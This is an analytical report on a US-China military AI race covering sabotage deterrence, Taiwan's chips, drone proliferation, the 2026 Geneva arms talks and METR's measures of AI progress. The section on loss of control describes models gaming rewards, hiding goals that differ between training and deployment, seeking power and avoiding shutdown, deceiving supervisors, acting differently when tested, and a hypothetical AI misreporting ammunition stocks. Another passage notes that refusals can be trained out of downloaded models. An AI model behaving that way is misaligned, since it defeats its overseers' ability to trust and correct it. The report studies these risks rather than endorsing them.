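A state that expected sabotage could hurry to finish before its rivals were ready to attack. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war, and called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States did not rule out responding to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case China's threat to attack would not be believable.

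Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming the proposal for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that if states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, it is safer to agree in advance on limited steps and keep talking. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing other countries' models.

States do not need a doctrine to start sabotaging each other, as the paper argues. But it also proposes that governments prepare such attacks and leave their own most valuable computers somewhat exposed. Those preparations would make a deliberate attack easier, whatever leaders originally intended.

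Taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat of sabotage works roughly as its proponents hope.

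The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. This does not contradict Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, because Delaney's definition of sabotage includes cyberattacks, which need not mean war. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and they are not fully independent, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to resist.

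### Hide the computers or leave them exposed?

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he also recommends hiding, dispersing and defending the computers. In his view, peace in the Cold War depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail, whereas threats of sabotage work only if a first strike would succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient, and Burdette and Demelash favour backup data centres in many protected locations.

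The two approaches require opposite measures. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney suggests they might also stop short of the highest level of computer security so that rivals could see what was happening. Weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal a model.

If both countries could protect their computers overnight, Mazarr's approach would probably be the safer one. But the work would take years, and a rival watching it might conclude, as Israel did before bombing the Osirak reactor, that it would soon lose its last good chance to attack. Countries that improved their protection slowly, at about the same pace, and explained some of what they were doing would give each other less reason to attack early.

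### Taiwan's chip factories

A war over Taiwan could damage American AI even without an attack on the United States, because American companies depend on advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. China depends less on those chips, because American export controls have restricted its access to them and pushed it to make its own. If a war or blockade stopped TSMC's factories, American AI would probably suffer more than Chinese AI.

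The damage would build slowly, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. If it had expected to double its computing capacity every year, one year without new chips would leave it with half the capacity it had planned, and two years with a quarter. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, though far fewer than in Taiwan.

As chip production in Arizona grows, the United States will lose less from a stoppage in Taiwan. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would therefore have a reason to act sooner. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, and there is no public evidence that its plans depend on chips. China's own economy also relies on Taiwanese chips for many ordinary products. Rendall and colleagues make the more limited argument that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become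 a war. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan.

China would probably gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories. They depend on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment, and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work. In "Broken Nest" (2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded. The threat might deter a Chinese government that wanted the chips, but not one that wanted to keep them from the United States.

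## Could the race end in loss of control, wide spread, stalemate or agreement?

A race could also go on for years without a war or a victor. In that time the rivals would hand more and more work to AI, other countries and armed groups would get the weapons, and the two leading governments might drift into a standoff or sign a treaty. These endings can overlap. For example, a standoff between the great powers would leave time for their drones to spread to other countries and armed groups.

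### How a race could cost humans control

Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for results that look right, and it may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training gives limited assurance because, as Rendall and colleagues explain, developers can see what a model does but mostly not why, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. An AI with the wrong goal could do harm without being conscious or hostile. Gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue both even if its goal sounds harmless.

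Researchers look for such faults by testing models, studying their internal workings and monitoring them in use. A race leaves less time for this, especially when AI does the research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and outside examiners need two months to study one. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a new model is ready every 18 days, and the company finishes three more before the examiners report. The examiners could also use AI to work faster, but they would then depend on systems that may share the fault they are looking for.

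Handing command and production over to AI makes it harder to stop using it. Suppose an AI model allocates fuel and ammunition for half an army and schedules the factories that supply it, and engineers notice that the model is misreporting stocks. Without a rival, the government could switch the model off for three months and investigate. In a race, acting on that suspicion would give the rival three months' advantage, and many of the officers who once did the work by hand would have left. The government would be tempted to patch the model and keep using it.

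Rendall and colleagues add that a race draws money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. More competitors also mean more chances for a fatal mistake. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one does so. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone.

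Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. A state that wins avoids the first danger, but winning does not protect it from an AI that its own engineers cannot control.

Aschenbrenner argues that the same danger is a reason to race. He writes that a country well ahead can use part of its lead for safety, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. A country six months ahead could pause for four months and still be first. The plan works only if the leader knows how large its lead is and is willing to give up most of it. Rendall and colleagues object that it also requires China not to attack in the meantime, and the American government to care about safety once it is ahead.

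### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They then ask what else would follow from these assumptions, rather than predicting what superintelligence will do.

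On these assumptions, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- *The rival has not noticed.* It may not realise what superintelligence means. But then it is not racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
- *The project is secret.* This is unlikely to last, because electricity use, supply chains and the activity of researchers would give the project away.
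- *The rival thinks it can win.* It may then hold its fire, but only in a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

If a rival's spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps up, but if they cannot, it has more reason to use force.

Even if the leader gets through all this, it will gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too quickly for anyone to copy it in time. Engineers would then have very little time to develop ways of controlling it. If they failed, the state would have lost control of something stronger than every army in the world, including its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in the decisive advantage should also expect a higher risk of losing control, but they take no position on how likely that loss is.

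If the engineers succeeded, the few officials or executives in charge of the AI could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones. The project would also have been developed in secret, without public debate. The United States might therefore lose its democracy by racing to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the milder stag hunt described earlier, the chance had to be above one half. So the more dangerous the race, the less trust each side needs to hold back, and imperfect inspections might be enough.

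This result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If a government valued racing alone at 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise back to one half. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that would race. It sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own AI and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the government does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. An agreement would have to cut the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10% to change the government's decision.

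The argument is strongest against people who fully accept the idea of a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner does. It is much weaker against an official who wants the United States to stay generally ahead in technology and does not expect AI to disarm anyone. Katzke and Futerman recognise that this was the dominant view in American politics when they wrote. Their model also leaves out the greedy states that Glaser describes. It applies to superintelligence and not to drones or cyber weapons, for which they suggest separate agreements.

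### What the evidence supports

Researchers have caught current models deceiving their supervisors and knowingly breaking rules to earn a reward. Models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The evaluation group METR examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reassurance based on limited capability gets weaker with each new model, since every developer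 in the race is trying to make its models more capable.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI may not succeed in gaining power, however. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

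Sceptics accept many of the laboratory findings but doubt the conclusions people draw from them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish four steps between a failure and an irreversible disaster. The failure has to cause serious harm in the real world, the harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. People live in many different places and conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave some able to rebuild.

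Fearon has a more basic objection, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, giving the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't help to estimate its size.

Gradual loss of control fits an arms race better than a sudden AI revolt. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions that gradually hand over authority until people cannot realistically take it back. Delegation alone does not amount to loss of control if people keep the right to decide, have something to replace the system with, and can change the arrangement. A race makes all three conditions harder to maintain. The early steps towards loss of control are well supported, but the case for the later ones rests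 mostly on argument. Even a small probability of losing control would matter a great deal because the harm could be permanent.

### Cheap drones and downloadable models

Only a few countries can train frontier models or build nuclear submarines, but much of military AI is far easier to obtain. A small attack drone of the kind used in Ukraine costs a few hundred dollars. Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep it for good, and remove its refusals with a little further training. Drones also spread through exports. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than thirty countries. Iran supplied attack drones to Russia, which now builds its own version, and to the Houthi movement in Yemen, which used drones against merchant ships in the Red Sea. Most of these weapons contain little AI, but their operators are gaining experience that will be useful when better software arrives.

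The most advanced models may also spread, but later. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1.4 million in six years, even if chips got no cheaper.

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers, but Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examined other groups, including smaller states, rebels and criminal groups. One of their cases is Mexico, where drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. But the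 attacks were already multiplying before those reports, so such training cannot explain most of the growth. Kempkey and colleagues also stress that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

They asked whether more wars of this kind would increase three larger dangers.

| Danger | Judgement | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | Likely to increase | Great powers contained their proxy wars in the past, and AI may also help them manage crises |
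| Harm from catastrophic terrorism | Likely to increase, mostly through more attempts and more successes | Planning an attack is easier than carrying it out |
| Loss of control over AI | Could increase | Smaller states and groups may not get models capable enough to be dangerous |

These judgements cover only direction, not size. Kempkey and colleagues call the link to loss of control the most speculative and do not try to quantify it. They also do not estimate the direct risk of great-power war, so they cannot compare the two.

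### When small wars draw in great powers

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the standard count of wars, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. A small war becomes a great-power war only if the great powers join on opposite sides, the fighting pressures them to escalate, and attempts to calm things down fail. Kempkey and colleagues multiply the chances of these three steps.

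Invented numbers can illustrate why the risk of great-power war depends most on how well diplomats manage crises. Suppose that in a given year 5% of the 61 conflicts have great powers on opposite sides, 10% of those bring serious pressure to escalate, and diplomats defuse 99% of the resulting crises. The expected number of great-power wars is then about 0.003 a year, or one in 330 years. If diplomats were slightly less successful and defused 95%, such wars would be five times as frequent, or one in 66 years.

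This is why the Cold War does not reassure Kempkey and colleagues, even though none of its proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. They attribute that outcome to communication between the two governments, hours to make decisions, an understanding of each other's nuclear red lines, and enough distance from local allies to restrain or disown them. Autonomous weapons could reduce both the time to decide and the distance from allies. The places they suggest watching include the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan. Rival great powers now back India and Pakistan for the first time.

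The Cold War record is still evidence that the risk from any one war is low. How low depends on how many wars one counts. If there had been sixty proxy wars, each with a 5% risk of escalation, the chance that none would escalate would have been about 5%. The record therefore makes a risk that high unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a risk of 1 or 2%, which would add up over many wars.

There is also a good case that armed groups will gain less from AI than people fear. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial drones in the 2016–17 battle for Mosul and still lost the city. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained chemists, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed about a dozen people. An AI adviser might have corrected some of its mistakes, but the sect would still have had to make, store and spread the gas. To build drones, armed groups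 also need motors, batteries and chips. Many of these come from China, which has restricted exports of some drone parts.

The wide spread of AI would not end the rivalry between the United States and China, but it might give them a shared interest in preventing further spread. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while still racing each other, because neither wanted more nuclear states. The spread of software is harder to stop, since no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

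### A costly standoff

Two rivals can also race hard without either gaining a lasting advantage. In Ukraine, both armies use drones to watch the ground for many kilometres on either side of the front, so neither can easily gather tanks for an attack, and the line moves slowly, with terrible loss of life. Armies that copied each other's improvements within weeks might stay deadlocked like this for years.

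Nuclear powers could hold out longer still. If Fearon is right that submarines, decoys and simple backups would preserve a state's ability to retaliate, neither side could use a lead in AI to dictate terms. Each would still have to keep spending to avoid falling behind. Katzke and Futerman cite a calculation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the $2.7 trillion the world's armed forces spent in 2016 could have both ended world poverty and raised spending on research and development by half, among other things.

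Nuclear powers in a standoff may also fight each other on a smaller scale. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were fighting in the mountains of Kargil a year later. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure that nobody will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer starting a small one. Uncrewed weapons could make small wars even more tempting.

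Deterrence also has to work every year. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. If the risk of failure is 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 39% over fifty years and 63% over a hundred. But that conclusion assumes the yearly risk does not keep falling. If the risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of deterrence ever failing would be about 18%. A stalemate is therefore most useful for the time it gives to make the weapons safer or reach an agreement. A race that kept changing the weapons would make that harder.

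### Would faster progress bring clarity?

Some scholars think speed could make a standoff safer. In "Racing toward Clarity", an essay in the same 2025 collection as Fearon's, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that developing AGI faster could increase strategic stability. On this view, the dangerous period is when nobody knows what AGI can do or who will have it, so it is better to get through it quickly.

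Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war helps explain why clarity might matter. It blames disagreement about who would win, as well as promises that no one can enforce. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Neither will accept less than 0.6, so no settlement can satisfy both, because their minimums add up to 1.2. If they learned that the true odds were 60 to 40, the stronger would accept 0.5 and the weaker 0.3, which leaves room for a deal.

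However, AGI might make the balance of power clear by showing that one side is about to pull far ahead, which is when a preventive attack is most tempting. States can also know what a technology can do without knowing how much of it a rival has, as the missile gap showed. And a faster race would leave less time to find misaligned AI. The argument for speed is strongest if AGI turns out to be easy to control and gives nobody a decisive advantage, but nobody can know either before the race is run.

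### Geneva, November 2026

The main forum for limiting autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Before the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that favoured a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

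Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. His account comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. A binding "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

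A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

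The new mandate is a small advance, because the previous one, from 2023, covered only elements of an instrument, not a whole one. But the United States and Russia can still veto whatever the experts produce.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without the consensus rule. Governments did so with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and wrote bans that the United States, Russia and China never joined. The landmine ban still led many countries to destroy their stocks, but Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that the great powers did not join would put its members under the same pressure from the start, and would not stop the race between those powers.

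### Declarations and direct talks

Governments have been more willing to sign statements of principle, though the great powers have become less so over time. At a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, both the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about sixty countries backed a more detailed document, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The United States has also shifted at the UN General Assembly, where only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, and the United States joined them in 2025.

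American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and Xi made a statement on nuclear launches. Neither the talks nor that statement limited any weapon. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing more Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety, which would not require a treaty.

On 23 November 2026, two days after the Geneva conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He had earlier set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, which governments have all but missed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments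 to meet the new deadline.

### What usually makes rivals stop

A frightening crisis can do more to bring about agreement than years of argument. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up their hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fujimoto and Benz trace nuclear arms control as a whole to the instability the arms race created. Governments also stop racing when they can no longer bear the cost. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships partly to escape building programmes they could hardly afford after the First World War.

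States give up weapons more easily when the weapons seem of little use. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks and its generals doubted that biological weapons were useful. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them. Agreement is also easier when rivals are roughly equal, since a state that is far ahead sees no reason to stop and one that is far behind does not want to make its inferiority permanent. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles in 1972, after it had caught up with the United States. Sometimes one rival changes course, as Germany did when it moved money from its fleet to its army.

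Few of these conditions hold for military AI in late 2026. The strike on the school in Minab shocked many people, but it did not bring two great powers to the edge of war. AI is costly, but companies pay much of the cost and expect to profit, and armies consider it useful. The most hopeful sign is that the United States and China are roughly equal, though each still seems to think it could come out ahead. Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than inspections, and Russia's objection to negotiating at all that night in Geneva supports their view.

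The agreements most likely in the near future are therefore narrow ones that require neither side to give up much, such as rules for encounters between uncrewed ships or a firmer promise about nuclear launches. States can also share safety methods without any agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It helped an enemy secure weapons aimed at American cities because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to alignment, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

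## Which unknowns decide the outcome?

Whether the race ends in war, stalemate or a treaty depends on things that were unknown in December 2026 for different reasons. Some facts are still undiscovered, such as whether AI can track submarines reliably, and research should eventually supply them. One side knows other facts but hides them, so its rivals need spies, inspectors or voluntary disclosure to learn them. Other unknowns are decisions that people have not yet made. The unknowns also interact, so a small difference in one can change the effect of another. More data helps little in predicting these interactions, and governments do better to leave themselves room for error.

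Confusing these kinds of ignorance can be harmful. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Spies could uncover the instruction, which was a hidden fact, but they could not uncover a decision to invade if Xi had not made one.

### How fast is AI improving?

A six-month lead may matter a great deal if AI improves quickly and very little if it improves slowly. METR measures the pace by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and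 colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Both trends start from 27 hours here.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 49 hours | 86 hours |
| After 1 year | 89 hours | 270 hours |
| After 2 years | 290 hours, about seven working weeks | 2,700 hours, more than a working year |
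| Growth over 2 years | 11 times | 102 times |

After two years the forecasts differ by a factor of more than nine. The slower trend is then only about a year behind the faster one, but armed forces often need two years or more to buy a system and train people to use it. By then the newest models could handle tasks 11 times as long as those the buyers had planned for if the slower trend holds, or 100 times as long if the faster one does.

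An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On the faster trend, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months.

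Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rose more regularly with task length, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

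Test tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is equivalent to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

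Models also lag on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In war, models may therefore improve much faster at hacking than at strategy. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while a general may wait weeks to learn whether an ultimatum worked and cannot try again.

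### Will the pace itself increase?

METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

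Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total rate. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

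Anthropic's acceleration may have a less dramatic explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments that now covers METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. It trained these models heavily by reinforcement learning, which means practice with rewards for good results. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so their acceleration may be the same one-off gain arriving later.

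Both explanations fit much of the public data, but they imply different futures. If the pace of progress doubled once and stays at that level, the next two years will bring four years of progress at the old rate. If it keeps doubling every six months, the same two years will bring roughly fifteen years of progress at the old rate.

OpenAI's records show an even sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose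 by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

This does not mean that ability is growing seven times as fast. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) puts their scores on a capabilities index at 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. The 2026 jump may also reflect a backlog. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain why two broader indexes show no similar break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed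 note. Another year of data should help show whether the jump came from a backlog or marks a lasting acceleration.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Whether faster progress makes attack more tempting depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at equal cost. Kempkey and colleagues think that small wars will speed up competition in military AI, but that the effect on the risk of great-power war depends partly on this balance.

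In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides invest more, the advantage can shift from the attacker to the defender. Suppose a border has 100 sectors, and each has room for 1,000 soldiers on either side. If both armies have 10,000 soldiers, a defender covering the whole border can put only 100 in each sector, while the attacker can send 1,000 against any one of them and break through. If both armies have 100,000, the defender can put 1,000 in every sector. The attacker still has room for only 1,000 in each, so it meets equal numbers in prepared positions.

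Software works in a similar way. An attacker needs one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes whatever it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better searching for software flaws helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses most of what the attacker finds. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, little is left to exploit. If AI keeps improving the search, software should go through a dangerous period and then become safer than it was before.

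In 2026, finding security flaws improved much faster than fixing them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, a surge that the security company VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. If both sides in the example find 90% of the flaws but the defender has fixed only 4%, the attacker is almost certain to have one it can use.

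The list makes things look worse than they are, since attackers can use a flaw that Anthropic reports privately only if they find it themselves. Attackers also seem to have limited capacity, because the share of recorded flaws that they exploit has stayed near 1.4%. But if that share holds while the number of flaws doubles, there will be twice as many attacks to stop. The evidence so far fits the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. Whether the second half holds depends on how quickly people can test and install repairs, and a warship at sea or a hospital cannot restart its computers whenever an update arrives.

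### Four competitions instead of one balance

A technology can help attackers in one kind of fighting and defenders in another. In *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025), RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette therefore divided future warfare into four competitions:

- *Quantity and quality.* A crewed ship or aircraft needs scarce, expensive people, whereas one operator may direct dozens of drones. The researchers expected AI to make numbers count for more.
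- *Hiding and finding.* AI can pick out a missile launcher from a flood of sensor data, but it can also run decoys and false radio traffic on a scale that human planners could not manage. RAND's team thought that such deception might help the hiders keep up.
- *Central and dispersed command.* A headquarters with enough AI could direct thousands of units in detail for as long as its communications work. If jamming cuts them, the advantage passes to forces whose junior officers and machines can act alone.
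- *Cyber attack and defence.* AI can search for flaws on behalf of either side, and the speed of repairs may decide who benefits.

A possible war over Taiwan shows why the combination matters. If large numbers and good hiding have the advantage, Taiwan could keep cheap drones and missile trucks in tunnels and garages, while an invasion fleet would have to cross open water. If finding and central command have the advantage, China could locate most of those weapons and destroy them in the first hours. In either case, both sides could buy much of the same software. Military exercises can reduce this uncertainty, but each side can practise only against an imitation of the other.

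### What the companies withheld

Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its data, but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the assessment was made public. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, there were several things METR could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing details about bottlenecks are a serious loss, because an intelligence explosion could stall if experiments cannot keep up with ideas. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and improving its models.

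Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

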